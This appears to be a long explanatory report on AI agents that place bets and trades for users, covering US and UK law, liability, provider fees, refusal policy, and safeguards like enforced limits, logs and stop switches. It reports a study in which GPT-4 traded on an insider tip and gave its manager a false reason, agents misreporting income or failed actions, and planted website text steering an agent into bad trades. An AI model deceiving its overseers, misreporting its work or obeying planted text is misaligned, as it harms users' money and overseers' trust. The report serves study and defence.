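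Advertisements for agents can mislead even without faked trades. Finder reports that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, has described its product as giving retail traders institutional-grade tools, and that Kraken's chief data officer wants its product to feel "like talking to your well-informed best friend". Even excellent tools do not give retail traders an institution's data, staff or trading costs. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises brokers to keep claims about AI agents accurate and balanced, and notes that other regulators have already brought charges over exaggerated claims about AI.

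### Duties to the user

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, requires anyone who acts as another person's agent to act loyally for that person's benefit, use the care and skill normal for such work, and stay within their authority. The agent may not profit from the position without that person's consent.

Under the Restatement, a person's consent to their agent's conflict of interest is valid only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would affect that person's judgement. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that both the person and the agent could reasonably expect. A general clause deep in an app's terms may not be enough.

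These duties bind people and companies, not programs. The Restatement treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. That could equally be the provider or the customer, and if it is the customer, nobody would owe them a duty of loyalty. Trades made by software can still be binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

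Since June 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security or an investment strategy. Investment advisers owe a broader duty of loyalty and care throughout the relationship. A customer who picks a share without any recommendation gets much less protection.

The central legal question is therefore whether an agent's choice counts as a recommendation or as advice. An agent told to "buy ten Ford shares" has nothing to recommend. When a user asks instead for little-known companies, the software makes the whole selection, and if the broker supplied that software, the result looks much like advice. The terms for Robinhood's employee testers state that the agent gives no investment advice or recommendations. That statement cannot settle the question, because US securities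 law voids contract terms that waive a firm's legal duties.

LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes whether an AI agent gives advice as an open question. If the agent does, regulators would still have to decide whether the adviser is the developer, the platform, or the firm that licenses the tool. The article expects the SEC to answer case by case, perhaps over years of litigation.

Event contracts may leave users with even less protection. Regulation Best Interest covers securities, while the CFTC regulates Kalshi's contracts. The National Futures Association, which supervises firms in the CFTC's markets, requires those firms to learn about a customer's finances and disclose the risks, but these rules do not amount to a general duty to recommend only what is best for the customer.

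The UK's broader Consumer Duty requires firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and support their financial objectives, whether or not the firms give advice. In April 2019, the FCA banned the sale of binary options to retail customers. A binary option pays a fixed sum or nothing depending on a price or other financial outcome, so an event contract on a share index closely resembles one. The Gambling Commission regulates sports betting in Britain.

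US regulators have so far mostly said that existing rules still apply. Ruppert wrote in January 2026 that FINRA's rules are meant to be neutral about technology and still bind firms that use AI. In June, two members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes any of the broker's duties, and what liability the agent's developer bears (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

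FINRA is more cautious about the agents that brokers use in their own work. In its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, it suggests that firms keep such agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Yet some brokerage customers can now give an agent direct access to trading. This difference is defensible if customers risk only their own money and understand the danger, so the quality of their consent matters even more.

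### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Finder compared Robinhood, Webull, Public and SoFi and found that all four brokers' terms leave responsibility with the user. Robinhood adds that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

This is reasonable for ordinary losses. If an agent follows the sample mandate and loses a $5 bet on inflation, the user has lost a bet they agreed to. It is harder to accept if the provider's software exceeds the limit and stakes $150. The user then has a plausible claim that the provider broke its promise, although disclaimers may reduce what the user can recover.

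Liability is hardest to assign when several parties may be at fault. Suppose someone plants false text on a website, and an outside agent reads it and buys worthless contracts. The developer built an agent that relied on the text, the broker gave it access to the market, and the user authorised it. LexBlog compares this to the long and inconclusive litigation over whether people who write cryptocurrency software are liable for what others do with it.

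Users also need evidence of what happened. Fier, a security specialist, warned in Security Magazine that agents act through access the user has already granted, so an attacker's commands can look like normal activity. A record of the instruction, the material the agent read and the order it placed would help users tell a bad bet from a fault.

An agent could break the law as well as lose money. US law defines spoofing, for example, as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone accepts it. LexBlog points out that nobody may have had that intention if software posted and withdrew the orders by its own logic. The CFTC's staff advisory of December 2024 reminded firms that existing law covers AI but did not resolve this question. Robinhood's employee testers accepted full responsibility for manipulative trading by the agent, even if they did not intend it. A contract like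 that can settle whether the user or the broker bears the cost, but it does not establish the intention that a regulator has to prove.

### Who earns money when the agent trades

A provider can profit from trades that lose its users money. Suppose it receives a quarter of Kalshi's fee. In the example of 100 bets of $5, the average user without an edge loses $18 and the provider earns $4.50. If the agent makes 1,000 such bets, the average loss rises to $180 and the provider earns $45. The best agent for this user would stop betting once it concluded that it could not beat the market, but the provider would earn the least from that agent.

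Ruppert lists badly designed rewards among the risks of AI agents, because an agent can pursue them at investors' expense. If developers keep whichever version of an agent produces the most revenue, and revenue comes from fees, they will tend to select agents that trade too much, even if nobody intends this.

Other ways of paying the provider have different faults. A provider that takes 20% of each win benefits from large stakes, because it shares the gains but not the losses. Its expected fee on a fair coin toss is 50 cents for a $5 stake and $10 for a $100 stake, all at the user's expense. A subscription of $10 a month gives the provider no reason to trade more often or raise stakes, but over the three months of the sample mandate it would use up half the loss limit. No method of payment is both fair to the provider and cheap for the user when the account is small.

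Ownership creates conflicts of interest too. Coinbase lets customers' agents trade and also runs one of the prediction-market platforms under investigation in New York. If a provider's affiliate takes the other side of a user's bet, their corporate group gains whatever the user loses. A provider may also have customers' agents on both sides of a trade. It can treat both customers fairly by giving neither agent information about the other's orders.

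Disclosure helps most when it is specific. A user learns almost nothing from "We may receive compensation from trading venues", although it is accurate. The weekly report in the sample mandate could instead show the user's loss beside the provider's earnings, such as "Your agent lost $18 this month. We earned $4.50 from its trades." A provider that would be embarrassed to send that message should probably change how it charges.

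## When an assistant should refuse, warn or carry out the trade

A user can fully understand a bet that breaks the law, cheats the counterparty or stakes next week's food money, and still ask an assistant to place it. The company that sets the assistant's behaviour has to decide in advance which requests the assistant should refuse, which it should warn about and which it should carry out.

### Grounds for refusing anyone

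The clearest case for refusal is a bet that is illegal where the user lives. An assistant often doesn't know where the user lives, so it should ask before placing a first bet. It should also refuse to hide the user's location from a venue, since people rarely need to do that for a bet they are allowed to make.

Venues check their customers' ages, but a 16-year-old using a parent's account has already got past that check, and the assistant may be the only safeguard left. If the conversation suggests that the user is a child, the assistant should refuse to place the bet or trade, even though it will sometimes annoy an adult by mistake.

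In Great Britain, people can block themselves from every licensed gambling website by registering once with a scheme called GAMSTOP. An assistant that finds an unlicensed site for someone who has registered undoes a decision they made to protect themselves. Refusing respects that decision, even if the person now wants to bet. The assistant can't see the register, but a request for "sites that aren't on GAMSTOP" is a strong sign that the user is on it. In the US, a state's exclusion list generally binds the operators that the state licenses. Kalshi denies that it needs a state licence, so someone on the list may still be able to trade there.

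Venues also have rules about who or what may bet. Kalshi provides an interface for trading programs, whereas many sportsbooks ban bots and bets on another person's behalf. Breaking such a rule can make a profitable bet unprofitable. For example, an agent that stakes $100 at even odds with a true 52% chance of winning makes $4 on average. If the bookmaker detects the agent and cancels 10% of its winning bets, returning only the stake, the agent loses $1.20 on average.

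Manipulation harms people who never agreed to the bet. A user might bet that a restaurant's online rating will fall below four stars, then ask the agent to write bad reviews. An agent can easily miss the connection if the user makes the bet in one conversation and asks for the reviews in another. Trading back and forth between two accounts to fake demand for a contract is also manipulation.

### Inside information in the inbox

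The same agent may read its user's work email and trade with their savings, so inside information is a particular risk. CFTC Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, bans trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty or after obtaining it by deception. Traders may still use much of what they know privately. A farmer may hedge based on what she knows about her own crop, and anyone may use a fact they found in public documents, as the agent did in the petroleum-reserve trade. But an employee who bets on their company's unannounced results is misusing information that belongs to the employer, much as the White House teleprompter operator did.

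Suppose an accountant at a car maker lets an agent read her mailbox so that it can arrange meetings. She also lets it bet $50 at a time on companies' results without asking her first. A draft of her own company's quarterly figures arrives by email. The agent's estimate that sales will beat a target jumps from 55% to 98%, so it buys "Yes" at 60 cents. The agent has used her account to trade on confidential figures before she has opened the email.

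Her legal position would be uncertain. Rule 180.1 applies to intentional or reckless conduct. She intended no wrongdoing, but a regulator could argue that it was reckless to connect the mailbox to the trading account. The records would also look very bad for her, because the email arrived minutes before the purchase.

Telling an agent to ignore confidential material may not be enough. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn ran GPT-4 as a simulated stock trader whose managers disapproved of insider trading. When the firm was under pressure and a colleague passed on a tip about a merger, GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of runs and usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Newer models may behave better, but even an obedient agent would struggle to work out what it would have forecast without the confidential material.

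It is safer to keep the trading agent out of the mailbox altogether, just as banks keep their merger advisers apart from their traders. The assistant should also refuse every contract about the user's employer, whether or not it has seen anything confidential. If it refused only after reading something confidential, the user would know from the refusal that news was coming.

Enforcement is increasing. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets after an exchange closed two cases against its own members over alleged trading on non-public information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. That should make it easier to link a suspicious trade to the trader's job.

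### Are event contracts gambling?

Nobody can yet say for certain which law applies to the most popular event contracts in the US. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps, a type of derivative over which federal law gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction. The states regard them as sports bets, and so argue that Kalshi needs gambling licences and must follow state rules, including limits on betting by people under 21.

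Four federal appeals courts have ruled on the question, and three have sided with the states. *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit backed Kalshi in April 2026. In August, an appeals court sided with Nevada and ruled that trading sports contracts on Kalshi is gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*.

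In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), the Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi in September on two grounds: the company had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps, and even if they were, federal law would not override the gambling laws of Ohio and Tennessee. Raymond's *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Maryland on 17 November, although the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

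The CFTC supports Kalshi. In October it undertook two rulemakings that treat sports event contracts, but not sportsbook wagers, as swaps, according to VitalLaw's *CFTC*. A customer who backs a team may see little difference between the two. Later that month the agency sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The next day, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

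The CFTC has also changed how it decides which contracts to allow. Its June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), included a definition of "gaming". Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the agency proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers on 3 December, and the next day approved a final rule that replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test.

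Only the Supreme Court can settle the dispute between the appeals courts, unless Congress changes the law. Ohio and 38 other states have asked the Court to hear New Jersey's case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Vladeck thinks the Court could intervene as soon as this term.

Until then, a developer has to choose a policy for users in the disputed states. The appeals rulings concern sports contracts and the exchange that lists them, so a customer's bet on inflation carries much less legal risk. A cautious assistant could refuse sports contracts wherever the state has ordered the venue to stop offering them, and apply the state's age limit for sports betting everywhere else. It would turn down a football contract for someone in Maryland but still buy that person a contract on interest rates. A more permissive developer could rely on the CFTC's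 view and leave the decision to the venue. In either case, the assistant should tell the user that the law is disputed.

### What AI developers allow

Some AI developers' rules are stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban using its services for "real money gambling". They also ban "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", including "financial activities and credit". The gambling ban has no minimum amount, so even a $5 bet at a sportsbook appears to break it. The rule on high-stakes actions covers only actions that materially affect someone's important interests, which a $5 share purchase presumably does not.

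It is unclear whether "gambling" includes event contracts. In *Confirming that prediction market apps (which are not gambling) are allowed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a rule against "sportsbook wagers" and asks whether prediction markets are allowed. Someone replies that they are legally financial instruments but function much like gambling in practice, which does not settle the question. OpenAI's rules for its shopping features also exclude online casinos and sportsbooks.

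OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (17 July 2025) requires users of ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites, to be at least 18 and prohibits them from using it to "Automate actions like stock trading or other investment transactions". Yet Robinhood's customers can choose an OpenAI model for the trading agents in its app. The two may be compatible, because the guidance covers OpenAI's own agent and the company can grant partners exceptions to its usage policies. Customers could still reasonably be confused that an OpenAI model may buy shares in one app but not in another. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* also lists separate terms for financial plugins and a ChatGPT wallet, so its approach to finance seems to be changing.

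Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no rule that mentions gambling. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Under the policy, a qualified person must review any "personalized recommendation to buy, sell, hold, or allocate among specific investment products" before anyone acts on it. "Carrying out a decision a person has already made" is exempt.

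Claude may therefore buy ten Ford shares for a user who asks for them. If the user wants Claude to pick the shares, the policy seems to require a reviewer with relevant training or experience, and most retail customers would not qualify. Anthropic gives securities and digital assets as examples of investment products but does not mention event contracts, so it isn't clear whether Claude may choose a bet on inflation without a reviewer.

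The policy also bans illegal activity and getting around other platforms' terms, which would cover an agent that poses as a person at a sportsbook. Anthropic's rules for its software directory exclude tools that execute "financial transactions on behalf of users" unless the company has given written permission.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, and to generally "err on the side of their autonomy". It also treats needless refusals as a real downside. A bet can also hurt the counterparty, but the counterparty has agreed to that risk, and the constitution treats such consent as relevant.

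Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 banned automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains", such as finance. This wording fits a bank that rejects a loan application better than a customer who wants to bet on football.

### How chatbots have answered gamblers

In September 2025, Jon Reed of the technology site CNET found that ChatGPT and Gemini responded inconsistently to signs of gambling harm. Reed asked both for betting tips, then for advice on problem gambling, then for tips again, and both suggested a bet on a college football game. When Reed started a new conversation with the question about problem gambling, both declined to give tips. In the first conversation, the earlier messages about betting may have outweighed the one about problem gambling.

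Kasra Ghaharian of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and colleagues asked gambling treatment professionals to assess two language models' answers to questions about gambling problems. The professionals worried that some of the wording might encourage someone to keep gambling.

Both were small tests of models that companies have since replaced. The four consumer apps in the 2026 World Cup test readily chose stakes, but the money was virtual and nobody had mentioned a gambling problem. Those results are weak evidence of how current assistants treat someone who has mentioned one.

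A developer could learn more by sending the same betting request after different conversations, such as one with no sign of harm, one where the user mentioned a gambling problem in the previous message, and one where they mentioned it 50 messages earlier. Rare failures take many trials to find. If an assistant gives betting tips to one in 100 people who have disclosed a problem, a test with 50 conversations has a 60% chance of missing the failure. About 300 conversations would reduce that chance to 5%.

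Many people with a gambling problem never mention it, so an assistant may also look for indirect signs, such as chasing losses late at night. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who ask for a bet have a problem, and the assistant flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 people with a problem and 49 without one, so about three-quarters of the people it flags don't have a problem. That is accurate enough to justify a question or a day's delay, but not to bar someone from betting. If a user says they can't stop, the assistant doesn't need to guess and should refuse.

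### Three positions on lawful bets

Developers could have assistants carry out every lawful request from an adult, refuse all zero-sum bets, or help on certain conditions.

The best-known argument for carrying out the request comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do or avoid something. Adults know better than a software company how much they value an evening's excitement. A company that overrules them on a $20 bet could as easily overrule them on a lottery ticket or an expensive dinner.

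Mill wrote that society must tolerate gambling, but found it much harder to decide whether people should be free to run a gambling house. The same distinction matters for assistants. An assistant that places a bet on request is like a friend who takes a betting slip to the shop, but one that suggests the next bet and earns its provider a fee is more like the gambling house.

The case for refusing every zero-sum bet has some eminent support. Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* described gambling as a sterile transfer of money that uses up time and resources, though he made an allowance for recreation. Islamic law forbids gambling outright. A supporter of refusal could add that most agents have shown no edge and that any winnings may come from casual traders. A flat rule also prevents a desperate gambler from talking the assistant into a bet by inventing a good reason.

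However, a flat ban would also block useful hedges and be hard to apply consistently. A one-day share trade is almost as zero-sum as a football bet, but few developers would call the trade gambling.

*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013), by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, suggests a narrower test, in which a government agency would approve a new financial product only if people were more likely to use it for insurance than for gambling. Posner and Weyl adapted the idea from insurance law. Since 1774, English law has banned people from insuring a stranger's life, because the policy would be a bet on when the stranger dies. An assistant could apply a similar test to each user by asking what loss the trade would offset. It would allow the ice-cream seller's rain contracts but refuse a small bet for fun, and that refusal is hard to justify if the user can afford to lose the money.

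In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), Colin Camerer and colleagues argued for a compromise they called asymmetric paternalism, which favours rules that greatly help people who are making a mistake and do little harm to everyone else. For example, an assistant might make users wait until the next day before placing a first bet of more than $100. Suppose 1,000 people ask for such a bet, and the wait bothers 980 of them as much as losing 50 cents would, for a total of $490. If the other 20 have a gambling problem and the wait saves two of them $500 each, the benefit is $1,000. The delay would not be worthwhile if it helped too few people, so a developer would have to measure how many it helps.

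For lawful bets by adults, conditional help has the strongest case. It lets users hedge, or bet for fun with money they can afford to lose, and the assistant can still refuse firmly when there are clear signs of harm. Its main weakness is that the provider sets the conditions, and a provider that earns money from trading has a reason to make them lax.

### Does refusal protect anyone?

A refusal restricts the user less than a ban, because the user can still open the venue's app and place the bet. Human brokers turn customers away too. But if three or four companies supplied nearly every assistant and all refused the same requests, people who rely on assistants, including some with disabilities, would lose a practical way to place those bets.

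Mill thought it right to stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because nobody wants to fall into the river. He thought that if the danger was only a risk, and the person knew about it, the decision was theirs. This supports warning a user who thinks most traders win, then placing the trade if they still want it. It offers less guidance on compulsive gamblers, who often know the odds and wish they could stop.

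Refusal may also achieve little if users can easily switch to another agent, and it can increase their losses if that agent is less careful. Suppose a user would lose an average of $18 with a careful assistant and $30 with a reckless one. If the careful assistant refuses 100 such users and 80 of them switch, the 20 who give up the trade save $360 in total, but the 80 who switch lose an extra $960. With these figures, refusal reduces total losses only if fewer than 60% of users switch.

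Norway's ban on slot machines suggests that many people don't switch when they lose one way to gamble. Ingeborg Lund found in a 2009 study that after the ban took effect in July 2007, former players gambled less, had fewer gambling problems and didn't move to other games in large numbers. But downloading another agent is much easier than finding an illegal slot machine, so people who want to bet online would probably switch more often.

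Refusal is therefore most useful when a small obstacle might stop the user, such as when someone is chasing a loss at two in the morning and may feel differently later that day. It is much less useful for a determined adult with $20 to spend, who might do better with an assistant that explains the fee and keeps the stake small.

The assistant's developer may also have a reason to refuse even when the user will switch to another assistant. Someone who declines to help with an insider trade avoids taking part in a wrong, even if the trade goes ahead. This argument is much weaker for a fair bet between adults, because there may be no wrong to avoid.

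### Warnings, delays and limits

General warnings seem to have very little effect. Philip Newall and colleagues (2022) tested the British slogan "When the fun stops, stop" in a randomised online experiment with real money and found that it did not reduce betting.

More specific messages do somewhat better, though nearly all players still carry on. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) compared two pop-up messages in 1.6 million online slot-machine sessions, each shown after 1,000 consecutive games. A plain message led 0.67% of players to stop. A message that also compared their play with other people's and mentioned common mistaken beliefs about gambling led 1.39% to stop.

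Wording can also change what people understand. In a 2020 study, Newall, Lukasz Walasek and Elliot Ludvig told some people that a game paid back 90% of the money bet and others, equivalently, that it kept 10%. The second group thought they were less likely to win. By the same reasoning, an assistant should tell a user "this trade costs you 54 cents on average" rather than give a percentage return, which is easier to misread.

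It is hard to tell how much loss disclosures help traders. In 2018, the European Union made sellers of contracts for difference publish the share of their customers who lose money, but it limited borrowing at the same time, so either rule could explain any change in trading. Evidence from lending is more encouraging. When Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011) showed some payday borrowers how the dollar cost of a loan adds up over several months, those borrowers went on to borrow about 11% less.

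A badly timed delay can backfire. When Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues (2016) interrupted students playing simulated blackjack, an eight-minute break increased their craving to continue. A short pause during play differs from an overnight wait before the first bet, so the study is not strong evidence against longer delays. It does suggest that an assistant should not assume that interrupting a user every few minutes helps.

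Limits that users choose have also had disappointing results. Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring (2019) prompted a random subset of 4,328 online gamblers in Finland to set a deposit limit. Many more of the prompted gamblers set one, but they did not gamble less than the rest over the next 90 days. They may have chosen limits too high to restrict them, or moved to another site when they reached them.

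Binding limits have worked better, at least in trading. In 2010 the CFTC capped how much US retail currency traders could borrow, and unlike the Finnish gamblers, these traders could not choose a higher limit. Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek (2019) found that the cap reduced trading volume by 23% and, among traders who had used high leverage, cut losses by 40%.

This evidence comes from websites and brokers, and a warning from an assistant in a conversation might be more persuasive or easier to ignore. Still, the evidence gives developers good reason not to rely on warnings to protect users. If a loss would seriously harm the user, the assistant should limit the stake or refuse. If the user can afford to lose, one specific sentence about the cost is enough.

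### Four requests

#### A $20 bet on a final

If an adult wants to put $20 on a team to win tonight's final, and the bet is lawful where they live, the assistant should place it. At 60 cents a contract, it can buy 32 "Yes" contracts for $19.20 plus a fee of 54 cents. The assistant can tell the user in one sentence that they will either gain $12.26 or lose $19.74.

The assistant should also check what the contract means by "win". Some contracts pay if the team lifts the trophy, and others only if it is ahead after normal time. This check will help the user more than a warning about gambling. The assistant has no reason to ask about the user's finances when the stake is $20, unless they have already mentioned debts or a gambling problem. If the assistant runs on an OpenAI model and the venue is a sportsbook, it should decline and explain that OpenAI's policy bans placing the bet.

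#### A hedge against a cancelled flight

A user has $400 in savings and has paid $600 for a nonrefundable hotel booking. She wants to buy a contract that pays out if her flight is cancelled, which has a 4% chance of happening. This is a hedge, and even someone who objects to gambling could accept it. The assistant should help her buy the contract, but only if its price is good.

Counting the hotel stay at what she paid for it, she has $1,000, which falls to $400 if the flight is cancelled. If her utility is logarithmic, the risk makes her position worth about $964 to her. Full cover takes 600 contracts. At 5 cents each, she would pay $32 including the fee and end up with $968 whatever happens, so the hedge is worthwhile. At 6 cents, she would pay just over $38 and end up with less than $962, which is worse than no cover. Buying 300 contracts at 6 cents would still help, making her position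 worth about $967.

The assistant should compare these prices with ordinary travel insurance, which might also cover illness. It should check the contract's terms, because a contract that pays when an airport has many cancellations may pay nothing if only her flight is cancelled. If she works for the airline and has seen the crew schedule, the assistant should refuse to make the trade.

#### Rent money on a crypto contract

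If a user has $900, owes $1,200 in rent on Friday, and wants to win the difference on Bitcoin contracts, the assistant should refuse to place the bet.

Suppose a user has $900, owes $1,200 in rent on Friday, and asks an assistant to win the difference by betting. If the landlord would evict them even after receiving $900, gambling might be their best chance. But no series of fair bets has more than a 75% chance of turning $900 into $1,200, fees reduce that chance further, and a user who loses may have nothing left. Most landlords would rather accept $900 on Friday and a date for the rest, so the assistant can offer to write a message proposing that and look for emergency rent assistance.

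If the user also describes chasing earlier losses, the assistant should mention a gambling helpline. It should keep refusing if the user returns ten minutes later and says the $900 was spare money after all. The user could still place the bet without help, but the refusal might delay them long enough for the landlord to reply.

#### Standing authority over $5,000

If a user asks an assistant to "grow" $5,000 by trading event contracts without asking for approval, the assistant should not accept the request in this form. It should first find out what the user is trying to achieve. If they want long-term growth, a diversified share fund that returned 7% in a year would earn them $350 without their having to beat other traders.

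An agent trading event contracts would have to overcome large costs. If it staked the equivalent of the whole account each month on 50-cent contracts, it would stake $60,000 in a year and pay $2,100 in fees, or 42% of the account. An agent without an edge would lose roughly that much on average, plus the spread and the cost of the AI model.

If the user still wants to try, the assistant can offer a $200 trial under a written mandate. The trial will show the user what the trades cost and how the agent interprets instructions, though it is too small to prove that the agent has an edge. If the $5,000 is most of the user's savings, the assistant should go no further than the trial. A wealthy user who understands the odds and can comfortably lose the whole sum has a much stronger claim to decide for themselves, so the assistant could increase the budget in stages.

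## Limits, monitoring and stopping an authorised agent

An agent with permission to make lawful trades can still misread a contract, stake too much or keep trading long after it should have stopped. The user needs to keep each mistake small and notice it early.

In late 2025, the AI company nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Four of the models lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60% of its $10,000.

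*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger case, in which 3,505 users put cryptocurrency into accounts in which only an AI agent could trade. This was in February and March 2026, and each trade cost 2.3% in fees. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by the same team, reports that after 21 days, 16.2% of the accounts had made a profit and the median account had lost about half its money. Users as a group still withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the larger accounts must have lost much less or traded little of their money.

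From June 2026, the team ran a second group of agents, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, these agents won 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for people on the same exchange. The people came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than average.

### A trial on paper

An agent should start with live prices and pretend money. This trial can show whether the agent follows its instructions, but a simulated profit is weak evidence that it will make money on real bets. Many of the agents in KellyBench found a profit when they tested their strategies on past seasons, then lost money when the new season began.

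NiftyTrader (2026) reports a similar contrast. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, gave an agent $100,000 in simulated money, and it gained about 7% in 30 days while the S&P 500 gained 4.5%. Along the way, the portfolio fell by 22%. Nesler also gave the agent about $30 of real money to bet on Kalshi, and it lost all of it.

A user can measure how much luck affects an agent's results by paper trading with two identical copies. In the second group of agents, copies with the same instructions finished about $3,500 apart. Starting a copy 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. If a new instruction improves results by less than the gap between identical copies, the user has no reason to think it helped.

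The pretend account should be about the size of the real one. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure sum about 10% below the gamble's average value when that average was $10, and 24% below when it was $10 million. The discount grew by only about 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so moving from $500 to $5,000 should change little, but a $500 trial is a weaker guide to how an agent would handle a pension.

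### A separate account with limits outside the model

After the trial, the user should open a separate account, put in only money they can afford to lose, and turn off borrowing and automatic top-ups. The agent should have permission only to trade. In Barton and colleagues' experiment, the software could swap one cryptocurrency for another but could not withdraw money or change the user's settings. That restriction would have prevented the mistaken $250,000 payment that Finder reported.

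Restricted access also reduces the damage from theft. NiftyTrader reports that the add-on marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular agent program, contained 1,184 malicious packages that spread wallet-stealing software. A thief who gets a trading-only key can still make bad trades but cannot withdraw the balance.

Instructions to a model are a poor substitute for enforced limits. When Barton and colleagues told agents to "allocate up to 33%" to a token, some treated 33% as a target and kept trading to get back to it. Asking for more careful reasoning did not help either. In the second group, agents often wrote down how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of the positions opened with this calculation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Agents probably did the calculation when they already intended to take a large risk, and then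 took it anyway.

The venue or the user's wallet should therefore enforce the limits. If neither can, a small ordinary program can hold the access key, check each order and reject any that is too large. Published designs rarely include such a check. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic trading agents, and none had a documented way to halt trading without waiting for the model. The code for seven was public, and none of those seven enforced a loss limit or a maximum position outside the model. These are research designs, but people who build their own agents copy them. *Agentic Trading* recommends independent limits for any real deployment.

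Limits can fail too. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in the second group had no protective order because the system had reached a quota. A limit program should not open a position unless it can also place the protective order. Event contracts make losses easier to limit, because the buyer can lose at most the purchase price plus the fee, and a small stake keeps that amount small from the start.

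### A log, a report and a stop

Before the result of each bet is known, the log should record the model version, the agent's forecast, the market price at the time, the stake, the sources the agent read and its reason for thinking the price was wrong. It should also quote the venue's settlement rule for the contract. The agent should write its forecast before it looks at the price, and the software should prevent it from editing old entries.

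Figures for an agent's results should come from the venue's records, not the agent's own reports. Some agents in the second group reported income from a type of payment that their simulated exchange never made. Agents can also treat a failed action as successful. In one of the team's tests, 14.9% of the agents' requests to other software failed even though the connection reported success.

A monthly report needs only the figures listed in the sample mandate, the balance, and any orders that the limits blocked. A blocked order costs the user nothing, but it shows that the agent tried to break a rule.

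The user must be able to stop the agent without relying on the model. Wang and Saxena note that TradingAgents, a widely copied design, takes more than 240 seconds to reach a decision, so an instruction typed into the chat could take effect several trades too late. Revoking the agent's access at the venue is quicker. The user should then cancel any orders still waiting and decide whether to sell the open contracts or let them settle. It is worth practising this during the first week with an order that nobody is likely to accept.

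Some events should stop the agent automatically. In one KellyBench run, Kimi K2.5 sent the same broken command about 50 times in a row. A program could suspend the agent after three identical failures, or whenever an order appears at the venue without a matching entry in the log. Only the user should be able to restart the agent.

### Stakes that rise after losses

People with gambling problems often raise their stakes to win back what they have lost. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether language models do something similar. They use "gambling addiction" only to describe a pattern of bets and do not claim that a model feels a craving.

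Six models played a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. Bets won 30% of the time and winning bets paid three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of the stake and the best choice was not to play. When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games, depending on the model. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games.

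Larger possible bets could explain some of this, so the researchers gave one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, one extra freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every stake is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

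Letting the model choose its stake once did little harm, but letting it choose again after a loss was damaging. It usually quit after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Part of the added harm therefore comes from playing longer, which would hurt a user just as much.

Across all six models, the share of the balance bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss, counting any reduction as zero. At that rate, a model that lost a $10 bet from a $100 balance would next bet about $14 of the remaining $90. A fixed $10 bet also becomes a larger share of a shrinking balance, but that effect came to only 10%.

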